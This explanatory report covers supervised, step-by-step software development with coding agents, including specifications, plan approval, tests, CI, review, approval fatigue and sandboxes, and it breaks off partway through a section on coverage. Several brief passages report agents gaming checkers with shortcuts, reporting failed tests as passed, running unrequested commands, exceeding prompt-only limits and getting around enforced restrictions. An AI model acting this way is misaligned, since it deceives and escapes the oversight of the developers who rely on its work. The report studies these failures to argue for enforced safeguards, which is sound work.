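# Supervised, step-by-step software development with language models: review, testing and the evidence on productivity

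## What does a supervised workflow with a coding model look like?

Software is text that a computer executes. A team keeps a program's text, the codebase, in a shared store called a repository. Developers normally change a copy of the codebase, then ask the team to accept the change. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write much of this text from a description in plain English. Supervised, step-by-step development is one way of using them. The team divides the work into stages, and a change moves to the next stage only if it passes a gate, which is a check made by a person or a program. The team sets the conditions for passing each gate, even when the model does nearly all of the writing.

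### One small change

Suppose an online shop emails a link to customers who forget their passwords. The link contains a long random code, and anyone who holds it can set a new password. The links never expire, so someone who breaks into a customer's mailbox can still use a two-year-old email to get into the account. The shop's security lead files a request to make the links expire after an hour.

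That sentence is too vague to build from. The hour could start when the shop creates the link or when the email arrives, and the customer might have to open the page within the hour or finish choosing the new password. The team settles these points in a *specification*, a written statement of what a change must do and how the team will check it, agreed before anyone writes code. In this specification, the hour starts when the shop creates the link, the customer must submit the new password before it ends, and a customer who is too late gets a page offering a fresh link. A model can draft the specification, but the security lead and the developer in charge have to approve it. If they disagree, they redraft it, which takes a few minutes because no code exists yet.

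The developer then gives the specification to a coding agent and asks for a plan. The agent searches the codebase and returns a list of steps: record when the shop creates each link, check the link's age when the customer submits a new password, reword the email, and add tests. It also reports that links already in people's mailboxes have no recorded creation time, and proposes treating them all as expired. The developer decides whether that is acceptable (it probably is, since those customers can ask for another link). If the plan also involved rewriting the login system, the developer would send it back.

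The agent now starts writing code, on a separate copy so that nothing it breaks reaches customers. It also writes tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one. One test creates a link, moves a pretend clock forward 59 minutes, opens the link and checks that the password form appears. Another moves the clock forward 61 minutes and checks for the "expired" page. When a test fails, the agent edits the code and tries again, often several times, with nobody watching. These tests are a weak check because the same agent wrote the code and the tests, so it can make the same mistake in both.

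Once the tests pass, the agent opens a *pull request* (PR), a proposed change to the codebase that the team checks and reviews before accepting it (Meta calls this a diff). The PR triggers *continuous integration* (CI), a system that automatically builds and tests every proposed change. CI runs the agent's new tests along with all the team's existing ones. Some teams also require a minimum *coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests execute. Security scanners often run at this point too. In 2026 GitHub, the largest host of shared code, extended its automatic scans to the work of other companies' coding agents (Bhati 2026, *Beyond Code Generation*). These scans look for vulnerable code, outside components with known flaws, and passwords or keys left in the code.

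At this gate a program decides, and one failure blocks the change. Suppose an old test fails because invitation links for new staff, which should last a week, now expire after an hour. The agent has put the one-hour limit in code that both kinds of link share. It reads the error message, gives each kind its own limit and resubmits. The agent's own tests didn't cover invitations, so only the old test could have caught the mistake.

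Next, a colleague reads the PR alongside the specification. She notices that the code checks the time when the customer opens the page, not when they submit the new password. Someone could open the page on a library computer and leave a working form on the screen all day. The agent's two tests still pass because they only open the link. The reviewer can approve the PR, request changes or reject it. She requests changes, the agent makes them, and CI starts again from the beginning. Review takes people's time even when little is wrong. Bhati cites a Google figure that the author of an average change spends about 60 minutes actively working on it between sending it for review and submitting it.

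*Merging* a change means accepting it into the shared codebase. A person may do this, or a program may do it once the reviewer has approved and CI has passed. Many teams rerun the tests against the latest codebase, because a colleague may have merged something incompatible since the last run. If the tests fail, the change goes back to its author.

Merged code can be released in stages. The shop turns the time limit on for 1% of customers, then 10%, then all of them, and a monitoring program tracks errors and completed resets at each step. At 10%, completed resets drop sharply among customers of one email provider. That provider holds back mail from unfamiliar senders, sometimes for more than an hour, so the links expire before they arrive. A failure like this in live software is called a *production incident*. The monitoring program halts the rollout, and the engineer on duty decides to turn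 the limit off and then *revert* the change, which means undoing the merge. The request returns to the specification stage because the code met the specification, but the specification was wrong.

### Where the gates come from

These practices predate AI. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published a procedure for inspecting code. A small group with fixed roles, including a moderator and the program's author, prepared separately, then met to go through the code and logged the defects they found. The moderator then checked the repairs. Inspection worked well at finding errors, but it took several people's time.

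Open-source contributors couldn't easily meet in person to review code, so they posted proposed changes to a mailing list, and whoever knew that part of the code replied. GitHub, which opened in 2008, made the pull request the standard way to do this, with comments next to the changed lines, and one colleague's approval often replaced the review meeting.

Teams used to work separately for weeks and then combine all their changes, which tended to go badly. Continuous integration (CI) was meant to fix this. Extreme Programming, a method that Kent Beck and others promoted in the late 1990s, had developers combine their work at least daily and run all the tests each time. Servers later ran the tests automatically. Combining changes this often is only practical if each one is small. A reviewer can also read a small change in one sitting, and undoing it affects little else.

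These practices developed when writing code took much of the time spent on a change. A reviewer could keep up with a colleague who produced a few changes a week, but may not be able to keep up with an agent that can produce a few an hour.

### Assistants, agents and whole projects

A *coding assistant* suggests code while a developer types, or answers questions about code. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to IntelliSense, a 1996 Microsoft feature that looked up names the programmer was likely to want next. The language-model version dates from 2021, when OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt at each. GitHub built its Copilot assistant on Codex the same year.

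A *coding agent* is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Michels and colleagues date the shift toward agents to 2024–2025. The most important difference for supervision is when a person first reads the code. A developer normally reads an assistant's suggestion within seconds and accepts or refuses it on the spot, but may not read an agent's code until the pull request, several hundred lines later. The early gates, the specification and the plan, are therefore more valuable with an agent than with an assistant, because they are the last points at which a person can easily correct the direction of the work.

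An agent also needs limits on what it can do. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) uses the word *harness* for everything that connects a model to a project: the files it can see, the tools it can run, its permissions, the log of its actions and the points where a person must approve. In the shop, the agent can write to its own copy and run tests, but it has no credentials for merging and no access to the customer database. Withholding a permission is a much stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to merge, because the agent might misread or ignore the instruction.

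The alternative to this supervised process is to hand a model a whole project and judge the result by running it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this "vibe coding" in February 2025. Michels and colleagues follow the programmer Simon Willison in excluding cases where a developer has reviewed, tested and understood all the code, even if a model wrote every line. The most extreme example in their evidence is the developer Peter Steinberger, who described running about a hundred agents at once on a single codebase without stopping to read what they wrote.

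This seems fine for a weekend project but is a bad idea for the shop, because trying out a feature can miss problems. Anyone who tried the reset link would see the email arrive and the new password work, but hardly anyone would leave the page open until the next day to see what happened.

Long unsupervised runs also had a poor record in the evidence Bhati gathered up to September 3, 2026. In the initial study of SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long programming tasks, no setup solved more than 30% of the tasks on the first attempt, and in 13.8% of runs the agent tried to get past the automatic checker with a shortcut instead of doing the work. Stronger models have come out since, so the success rate has probably risen, but it is less clear that the shortcuts have gone away. Mandl and Mandl treat "zero-touch" development, in which AI systems carry out most of the work from analysis to operation,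 as a limiting case rather than a stage companies should plan to reach, because people still have to set the goals and verify and approve the results.

### How much of the code AI writes

At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review that code. Figures for other companies are less reliable. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. These are guesses about their own work, and "significantly assisted" is a broad category. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

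People can still be heavily involved in development when AI writes a high share of the code. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. The 75% is a share of code, while the 88% is a share of changes. A developer who rejects a plan or points out the library-computer problem may not type a line of the final code, but the change still needed her. People may also have read the other 12% of changes, since a reviewer can read a change, find nothing wrong and approve it.

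Bhati cites SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote virtually all of the code that the user kept, and in 23% the human wrote all of it. Only 44% of what the agents produced ended up in the users' saved work.

### How researchers measure the effect

It is hard to tell whether any of this makes a team faster, because developers who take up a new tool early tend to differ from those who don't. A *randomized trial* addresses this by assigning the tool to people or tasks by chance. Researchers might recruit 200 developers, give an agent to a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups two months later. Talent, enthusiasm and awkward projects should be spread about equally between the groups, so a difference too large to be luck comes from the tool. Researchers can also randomize by task. In early 2025, METR, a group that evaluates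 AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. This compares developers with themselves, which helps with so few participants. One weakness of randomized trials is that participants know whether they have the tool. Trials also take months to run and write up, so the results usually describe an older generation of tools than the one on sale, and they cover only the kinds of people and work studied.

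Companies and code-hosting sites have records on far more developers than any trial can recruit, but nobody drew lots to decide who in those records got the tool. The usual substitute is a *difference-in-differences* study: a comparison of the change over time among adopters with the change among those who have not adopted. Suppose adopters of an agent go from 4 merged PRs a month to 7, while non-adopters go from 3 to 4 over the same months. Something lifted everybody, perhaps a busy season, and the method subtracts it:

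(7 − 4) − (4 − 3) = 2 extra PRs a month.

The estimate is right only if the adopters' output would have risen as much as the non-adopters' without the agent. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in step before the adoption date, but not afterwards, because nobody can observe what the adopters would have done without the agent. If a developer adopts an agent because she is about to start a big new project, the assumption fails, and researchers would count her extra work as an effect of the tool.

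Both designs need something to count, and the most convenient choice is *PR throughput*, the number of pull requests a developer produces in a given time. It ignores size and value, so a spelling correction counts as much as a new payment system. A team can raise it by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, which is tempting when a company sets a target of doubling its output, as one has. PR throughput also leaves out *review load*, the number of changes each reviewer handles in a given time. Bhati proposes counting a change only after it has passed review, testing, security, deployment and operation. By that measure, the shop has made one change once a corrected version of the time limit works for all its customers. By PR throughput, it has made three: the original, the revert and the correction.

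## How should the work be divided, and where should a person approve it?

A person had to approve the specification, the plan and the code for the password-link change. Each approval takes time, and someone who gives dozens a day will probably stop looking closely. A team therefore has to choose what a person approves, how much work the agent does between approvals, and which checks to leave to a program.

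### One feature from start to finish

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a staged process. Barbara Weber, of the University of St. Gallen, built a program that helps her grade exams. A language model proposes a score for each answer, and the teacher accepts or changes it. Weber wrote no code by hand. A coding agent drafted everything, and each feature went through the same four steps.

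The first step was a *user story*, a description of one thing a user needs, small enough to release on its own. Each story had *acceptance criteria*, the conditions the finished feature must meet, and Weber approved these before the agent built anything. One story covered the rule that the program must never accept a proposed score by itself. Its criterion was that if the teacher has not acted on a question, the program records no score and the question stays pending.

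Next, the agent drafted a specification, which Weber also approved. It covered what to build, why, how it fitted the existing design and what the tests had to verify.

The agent then wrote the tests before the code. Tests for a feature that doesn't exist yet should fail, which programmers call "red". The agent then wrote code until they passed, or went "green". The red stage exposes faulty tests, because a test that passes before the feature exists can't be testing the feature. For the scoring story, one test checked that the program held no decision about a question before the teacher acted.

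Finally, Weber tried the feature on real data. The change went through a pull request, which could be merged only after it passed CI and she was satisfied with the running program. She did not read the code line by line. So a person approved the story, the specification and the behavior, and only programs checked the code itself.

The first version took three working days, and Weber used the program to grade a real exam with 27 students. By July 9, 2026, it had 62 stories and 804 tests. But approving a specification didn't guarantee a useful feature. The agent built a report for students exactly as specified, but the criteria asked for checkboxes and the students needed feedback they could read. Fixing it took two revisions, each done in minutes. Weber and colleagues conclude that some requirements, such as data protection, belong in the specification from the start, while others only become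 clear when someone uses a rough version, which an agent can build quickly.

Her situation was unusually favorable. She was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so she could judge a feature without waiting for anyone. A teacher also still sees every score, which limits the damage a bug can do. Her case doesn't justify merging code that nobody has read at an online shop or a bank.

### Gates the agent cannot skip

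On the fifth day Weber introduced a rule that every change should go through a pull request, but nothing enforced it. That same day, while repairing some broken screens, the agent proposed, edited and saved code many times in a single turn. Only 5 of the day's 39 saved code changes had a specification, and eight rounds of work on the screens had no test. Weber could see this only afterwards, in the records. The next day she blocked the agent from writing directly to the shared codebase. After that, 26 of 27 code changes came with a test and 22 with a specification. This is a before-and-after comparison of one developer, but the likely explanation is that the agent could ignore the rule and couldn't get past the block.

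*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes using CodeScribe, an open-source tool for scientific programming, to translate parts of a large particle-physics program from Fortran into C++. People who know the physics write the specification and the plan, which the agents can read but not change. An author agent translates some files, a reviewer agent checks them, and the reviewer's findings go into the next cycle. The loop stops after five cycles by default, or earlier if the reviewer raises no more issues or the author agent reports that the work is complete. If the author agent ends the loop, nobody reviews its last pass.

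Acceptance therefore happens outside the loop. A program deliberately alters the translated file and confirms that a benchmark result changes, which shows that the benchmark uses the file. It then runs the unaltered file and compares the result with the original program's. After these checks, a person records the approval in a file that the agents can't write to. The agents work on groups of about five files, and a script blocks new groups while three finished groups are waiting for approval or while a waiting group contains a failed file. This limit keeps the agents from producing more work than people have time to check, and it would be easy to copy elsewhere.

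Dhruv and colleagues ran the same task fourteen times with different setups. No pass exceeded the limits when CodeScribe enforced them, but when they were only instructions in a prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one pass ran to 67 rounds despite a limit of 30. With the model Opus 5, CodeScribe's loop cost $0.95 to $1.07 per finished file, compared with $1.98 to $2.91 for a setup in which many agents translated files in parallel. The two finished similar numbers of files. All fourteen runs included human approval, so they can't show how much the approvals improved the code.

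An agent's own report is also not enough to approve its work. Hung and Yeung (2025), in *Re-opening open-source science through AI assisted development*, warn that agents sometimes report that failed tests have passed. CI avoids this by running the tests itself.

### The arithmetic of small steps

The usual argument for dividing work into small steps is that errors compound. Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance that all ten are right is

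0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Now put a check after every step. Suppose it catches 80% of faults and the agent repairs whatever it catches. A step then leaves a fault behind only 5% × 20% = 1% of the time, and the whole task succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%.

The alternative is a single check at the end. By then the change is ten times as long, and suppose the reviewer, who can't read it all carefully, catches only 40% of the faults. Each step now leaves a fault behind 5% × 60% = 3% of the time, so the result is

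0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

The difference between 90% and 74% comes entirely from the assumption that the reviewer catches fewer faults in a big change. If the final check also caught 80%, it would do as well as the ten small checks, with nine fewer interruptions. The section on human review covers how much reviewers miss as changes grow.

Small steps may have a second advantage, which the calculation leaves out. They allow a fault to be caught before later steps that might build on it. Suppose the shop's agent records each link's creation time in the wrong time zone in step two. The expiry check, the email and the tests would all inherit the error. If a fault is equally likely in any of the ten steps, an average of four and a half steps follow it, and some of those will need redoing. This advantage disappears if the steps are independent, as when an agent corrects spelling in fifty help pages.

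The calculation also assumes that faults are independent and that repairs don't introduce new ones. It leaves out faults in the specification, which would have made Weber's student report useless even if the agent had got all ten steps right.

Some evidence suggests that an automatic check after each step helps. In *Managing the Stochastic*, Thompson (2025) had a program check each piece of generated code and return any error message to the model for another attempt. On three programming tasks, this raised success by up to 66 percentage points for models that could follow instructions, using 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation. But the models had at most 15 billion parameters and were far weaker than those that now run coding agents.

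### What happened when developers split the work

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) compared large and small steps on real work. They watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent on 33 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) in open-source projects the developers had contributed to before. The sessions took about an hour each in early 2025 and used the Cursor code editor's agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers were satisfied with the fix for 16 issues, or 55% when excluding four issues they dropped for unrelated reasons.

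Developers who gave the agent the whole issue to solve succeeded on 38% of their issues. Those who divided the issue into sub-tasks, asked for one at a time and moved on when they were satisfied with it succeeded on 83%. Splitting took more effort, an average of 11 prompts per issue against 7.

The gap is large but rests on very few issues (the percentages fit 6 successes out of 16 and 10 out of 12). The developers also chose their own strategies. One reported handing over self-contained issues whole and giving the agent more direction on issues that touched many parts of the code. If others did the same, the step-by-step group did better despite having the harder issues.

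Other differences could have inflated the gap. The developers who split the work read existing code themselves on 83% of their issues, compared with 60% for the rest. They also more often told the agent things it couldn't have found in the issue or the test output, such as a project's unwritten conventions. Developers resolved 14 of the 22 issues where they supplied such knowledge and 2 of the 7 where they didn't. So the benefit may have come partly from what the developers knew, and the small steps may have given them more chances to tell the agent.

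Developers seem to prefer small steps for important code. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on large companies' live software usually delegated only small, well-bounded tasks, the kind an agent finishes in a minute or less.

### Approving the plan

A plan is quick to read and easy to change, which makes it an attractive point for a person to approve the work. HULA, an agent that the software company Atlassian built into its task tracker Jira, had engineers review its plan before it wrote any code. An engineer picked a task, and HULA found the relevant files and drafted a plan. The engineer could edit the plan, ask for a new one or approve it. HULA then wrote the code, and the engineer decided whether to open a pull request for colleagues to review. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues,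 2024) reports what happened to 663 tasks over two months in 2024, when HULA ran on GPT-4.

| Stage | Tasks remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer started HULA | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged it | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved most of the plans and then abandoned three quarters of the resulting code, so an approved plan was weak evidence that the code would be good. The engineers may not have rated the plans highly either, since only 41% of users in a survey of 109 agreed that the planned changes matched the task description. Approving a plan took one click, and some people probably did it just to see the resulting code. Others may have finished the work by hand, which would appear in the table as a failure.

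The task descriptions were part of the problem. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested HULA without human help, it found exactly the right files for 15% of 369 old Atlassian tasks, compared with 84% of tasks on a public benchmark. The benchmark's descriptions were about four times as long as Atlassian's, though its tasks also changed fewer files and used only one programming language.

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so the 25% figure is out of date. In Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, an undated account of how the company wants development to work, people still approve the plan, but the next checkpoint is looser because agents write the code in the background and open the pull request themselves.

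A person can also read a plan carefully and still make the wrong decision. Weber once suggested gathering her program's scoring rules in one place. The agent advised against it as over-engineering, and she approved a specification that followed the advice. That afternoon she added a second way of grading. Each screen had its own copy of the rules, the copies became inconsistent, and about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results. She had the rules consolidated that night.

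It helps if the plan marks where the agent is guessing. Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026), in *A-SAW*, report on a large software company where agents draft design documents and a person must approve each one. The templates tell the agent to mark a gap in its information instead of filling it with something plausible. In 13 matched pairs, the drafts scored a median of 19 percentage points higher than documents people had written, and their scores varied much less. Even so, 11 of 13 practitioners rejected using unreviewed output, and one warned that polished drafts might tempt reviewers to skip the review. The practitioners' trust depended on how much the agent had to infer beyond the data in the repository. In the shop's plan, the item about old links with no recorded creation time needed the most careful reading, because nothing in the codebase could settle it.

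### Specification-driven development

In *specification-driven development*, the team treats the specification as its main product and keeps maintaining it after the initial approval. Agents generate both the code and the tests from it. GitHub released a toolkit for this, Spec Kit, in September 2025.

Farrag (2026) argues in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* that the same prompt can produce different code each time, so whatever a specification leaves open may come out differently whenever an agent regenerates the code. In CodeScribe's runs, for example, the specification didn't cover how to translate one file that defines levels of numerical precision. Some runs produced real number types and others plain integers, and both versions passed every benchmark. Only one run flagged the gap for a person.

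Farrag concludes that a lack of discipline in writing specifications, rather than the capability of the models, now limits how dependable AI-assisted software is. Farrag bases this on a review of 67 sources and a four-month pilot in three web-development teams, which Farrag calls illustrative. This evidence makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't test it.

The most detailed later case is from Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) followed one experienced engineer who built a digital-signature service with several agents in August and September 2025. Each specification was a structured prompt that stated the goal, what was out of scope, which files the agent should touch, which tests had to pass and which actions were forbidden. The engineer checked each piece of core code, such as business rules, as the agent produced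 it. An agent worked alone on routine code, such as connections to other systems. CI blocked anything with less than 90% test coverage.

The engineer delivered five features (25 user stories) in nine weeks, whereas the bank had planned eighteen weeks for a team of four. The engineer accepted 90% of the generated code at first review without structural changes. Testing after validation found one defect, and Vilas Boas and colleagues report none after release. Staffing cost R$60,000 against a budget of R$492,000. All 113 integration tests passed, but this is weak evidence of quality because no feature could ship until its tests passed.

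These numbers are impressive, but the study design is weak. It covered one project, the engineer also collected the data, and nobody built the same service without specifications. At least one figure is also wrong. Vilas Boas and colleagues describe a fall from 8.93 to 2.2 hours per unit of work as a 51% reduction, but it would be 75%, and another of their tables gives 0.46 hours. The project does show that the approach can work for an expert who knows the codebase, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the specifications.

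Specifications have costs:

- Someone has to write them. In the HULA survey, 14 engineers complained about the effort of describing tasks in enough detail.
- They miss things nobody has written down. At Itaú the most common source of rework was older systems whose behavior was undocumented, and fixing the result cost more than a fuller specification would have.
- Gates add waiting time. At Itaú, features took 15 to 20 days to get through the process even as the engineer's output rose, because they had to wait for test windows and accessibility sign-offs.

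*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) surveys proposals for changing how teams accept code. Six of the documents it covers would have people review the instructions given to the agent, and four of those would have this replace code review. The precision file is a good argument against replacing code review, since a reviewer who read only that specification would probably have approved it.

### Do better agents justify larger steps?

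The illustrative calculation can be rerun with a better agent that gets 99% of steps right.

| Task | No checks | Check after every step (catches 80%) | One final check (catches 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, each 95% likely to be right | 60% | 90% | 74% |
| 10 steps, each 99% likely to be right | 90% | 98% | 94% |
| 50 steps, each 99% likely to be right | 61% | 90% | 74% |

On the same ten-step task, frequent checks are much less valuable with the better agent. The gap between many checks and one shrinks from about 16 points to about 4, and a busy team could reasonably decide that nine extra interruptions aren't worth it. But people tend to give better agents bigger tasks. An agent that makes a fifth as many mistakes per step but takes on five times as many steps will make about as many mistakes per task as before, so frequent checks become about as valuable as they were.

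A step, meaning the work between two approvals, can grow roughly as fast as the agent's error rate falls, but only up to a point. A better agent doesn't make the reviewer read faster, and it still can't know a requirement that exists only in someone's head, which is what went wrong with Weber's student report and Itaú's older systems. Better agents may notice such gaps more often and ask about them, but none of these studies measured that, and none varied the size of the steps with a current model. Kumar and colleagues come closest, but their model is several generations old.

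The type of work is probably a better guide than the quality of the agent to when a person should review it. CodeScribe's agents can safely translate fifteen files before a person reviews them, because the old program provides the right answers to check against. A change to the shop's refund rules has no such reference, so it deserves early review even if it is ten lines long. How easily the team can undo a mistake also matters. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* has a rule that sends low-risk, reversible security fixes straight to a coding agent, which opens a pull request. Anything severe goes to an engineer before the agent changes anything. The workflow in *Loop Engineering* (2026) similarly reserves people's effort for a few gates with serious consequences.

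### Approvals during a session

Many coding agents also pause mid-task for the user's permission to take an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The user can allow the action once, allow that kind of action for the rest of the session, refuse it, or turn off permission requests.

These prompts cover risks that code review can't. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. In Kumar and colleagues' sessions, the agent ran commands after 10% of the developers' prompts that hadn't asked for any. One developer lost a test log while reading it, and another had to abandon an issue because a long series of commands had corrupted the working environment.

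People stop reading approval prompts, a problem researchers call *approval fatigue*. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because the heaviest users both see more incidents and face more prompts. The participants came from LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

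*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines, so fast approval doesn't necessarily mean trust.

Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, and also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to have moved from approving every action in advance to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise, but it only works while someone is watching and only for actions the user can undo.

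*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. ("YOLO mode" is a common nickname for running an agent with all approval prompts off.) The user's approval was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the actions had gone through automatically, and in 31, the prompt hadn't told the user enough to decide, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever the file contains, which the prompt doesn't show. Some users had switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. Because these are all reports of problems, they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

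A *sandbox* is a closed environment in which the agent can access only certain files and, usually, only certain network addresses. This limits the damage the agent can do, so it can act without asking and most approval prompts become unnecessary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. With fewer prompts, people should also read the remaining ones more carefully, though the 84% figure doesn't measure that.

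A sandbox protects only as well as it is configured. If it contains a working password for the customer database, the agent can use that password. When agents can't do something one way, they look for another. This is often helpful, but users in *Let the Agent Do It?* could experience it as overreach when they had meant to refuse the whole idea, not just one command. Dhruv and colleagues cite an August 2026 METR investigation in which agents working at scale got around well-enforced restrictions to finish their tasks.

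Other designs aim to make approval prompts more selective. Users can write rules in advance, or a second model can judge each action and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes weaknesses in both approaches. A rule written in advance may not fit a later situation, and automated reviewers have missed some overreach in tests with deliberately ambiguous requests.

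The shop could sensibly give the agent a sandbox containing a copy of the codebase and some made-up customer records. The agent could run its tests there hundreds of times without asking, but it would have to ask the developer before installing an outside component or contacting another system. That might happen twice in an afternoon, so the developer would have time to read each request.

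## What can tests show about code a model wrote?

A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result for one input. When an agent does the work, it often chooses both the input and the expected result. Before trusting a list of passed tests, a developer needs to know where the expected results came from and how many wrong versions of the code would also have passed.

### Writing the test first

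Weber's agent wrote its tests before its code, and she judged the finished feature by using it. A person can also approve the tests before the agent starts on the code. Suppose the shop's manager asks for "10% off orders over 100". The loop then runs as follows.

1. The agent turns the request into examples: an order of 150 costs 135, an order of 50 costs 50, and an order of exactly 100 costs 100.
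2. The developer reads the examples and asks the manager about the order of exactly 100. The manager wants it to get the discount, so the developer changes the expected price to 90 and approves the tests.
3. The agent runs the tests on the existing code. The tests at 150 and 100 fail, as they should, because the shop has no discount yet. The test at 50 already passes and only guards against a mistake in the new code.
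4. The agent writes code and reruns the tests until all three pass.
5. CI runs all the team's other tests, in case the new code has broken something else, such as the calculation of refunds.

The developer's question to the manager is the most valuable part of this. Without it, the agent would probably have read "over 100" the same way in the code as in the test, so the test would have passed and customers who spent exactly 100 would have paid full price. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes its tests first because exact expected results force it to settle whatever the request leaves vague. That seems useful, but an agent working alone can still settle the question wrongly.

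In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how often code that passes a model's own tests is still wrong. They used 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue has hidden tests, taken from the fix that the project's developers merged. For each issue, one system wrote a fix and another wrote a test, both using the same model and description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed the generated test, but 50 of those (22%) failed the hidden tests or broke existing ones. With GPT-4o the figure was 33%. Both models are several generations old, so current rates are probably lower.

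Ahmed and colleagues then let the model keep revising the fixes that had failed. Another 22 of Claude's fixes passed this way, and 14 of them were wrong. These issues were harder to begin with, but a fix that passes after many attempts still deserves more suspicion than one that passes immediately. In one case, a Django page displayed stored data in the wrong format. The generated test checked one ordinary value, which the revised code handled correctly. But when the code couldn't convert a value, it showed the placeholder for an empty field, whereas the developers' own test required it to show the value.

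Better tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the hidden tests to work from, 5.8% of Claude's passing fixes and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke an existing test. This is why the loop ends with another run of the whole suite.

### Can people tell when a test is wrong?

The loop works only if the person approving the tests notices when an expected result is wrong. The results of two experiments suggest quite different odds of that.

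In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), 15 programmers each did three small tasks, which involved finding the correct version of a function among several, most of them faulty. Participants who had only the code succeeded 40% of the time. In another condition, the tool first asked them whether each of two generated tests should pass, then discarded the versions that contradicted their answers. Success rose to 84%, and participants reported less mental effort.

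Some of that gain came from the tool discarding wrong versions, which left participants fewer to read. But a wrong answer makes the tool discard every correct version.

People did worse when they had to supply the expected result themselves. Their success rate was 64%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the rate without tests. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, but half of the participants wrote 3. Everyone who saw a ready-made test with the answer 0 accepted it. The study did not test whether people would also accept a ready-made test with the answer 3, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that they might.

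In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions and asked whether each assertion was right. An *assertion* is a line of code that checks a condition and fails if the condition is false. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. On one function, 92% accepted the correct assertion but only 10% spotted the faulty one. Plain-English explanations didn't help, and explanations that left something out made people more confident than no explanation.

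A likely reason for the difference is that Kaufman and colleagues used assertions that were general rules, such as "every item in the result appears in both lists, in order, without repeats". To find a fault in such a rule, a reader has to think of a case that breaks it. Fakhoury and colleagues mostly asked about single cases, which are easier to check against what the reader wants. Neither experiment compared the two kinds directly, but it seems sensible for an agent to present its tests as concrete examples, with the borderline cases first.

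### Coverage and mutation score

Even if every expected result is right, the tests may check too little. Here is the shop's discount as a small Python function:

```
def price(total):
    if total >= 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

*Line coverage* is the share of lines that the tests run. *Branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that they trigger. The "if" line has two outcomes, because the total either reaches 100 or doesn't. A single test with a total of 150 runs every line but triggers only one of the two outcomes, so line coverage is 100% and branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test with a total of 50 raises branch coverage to 100%.

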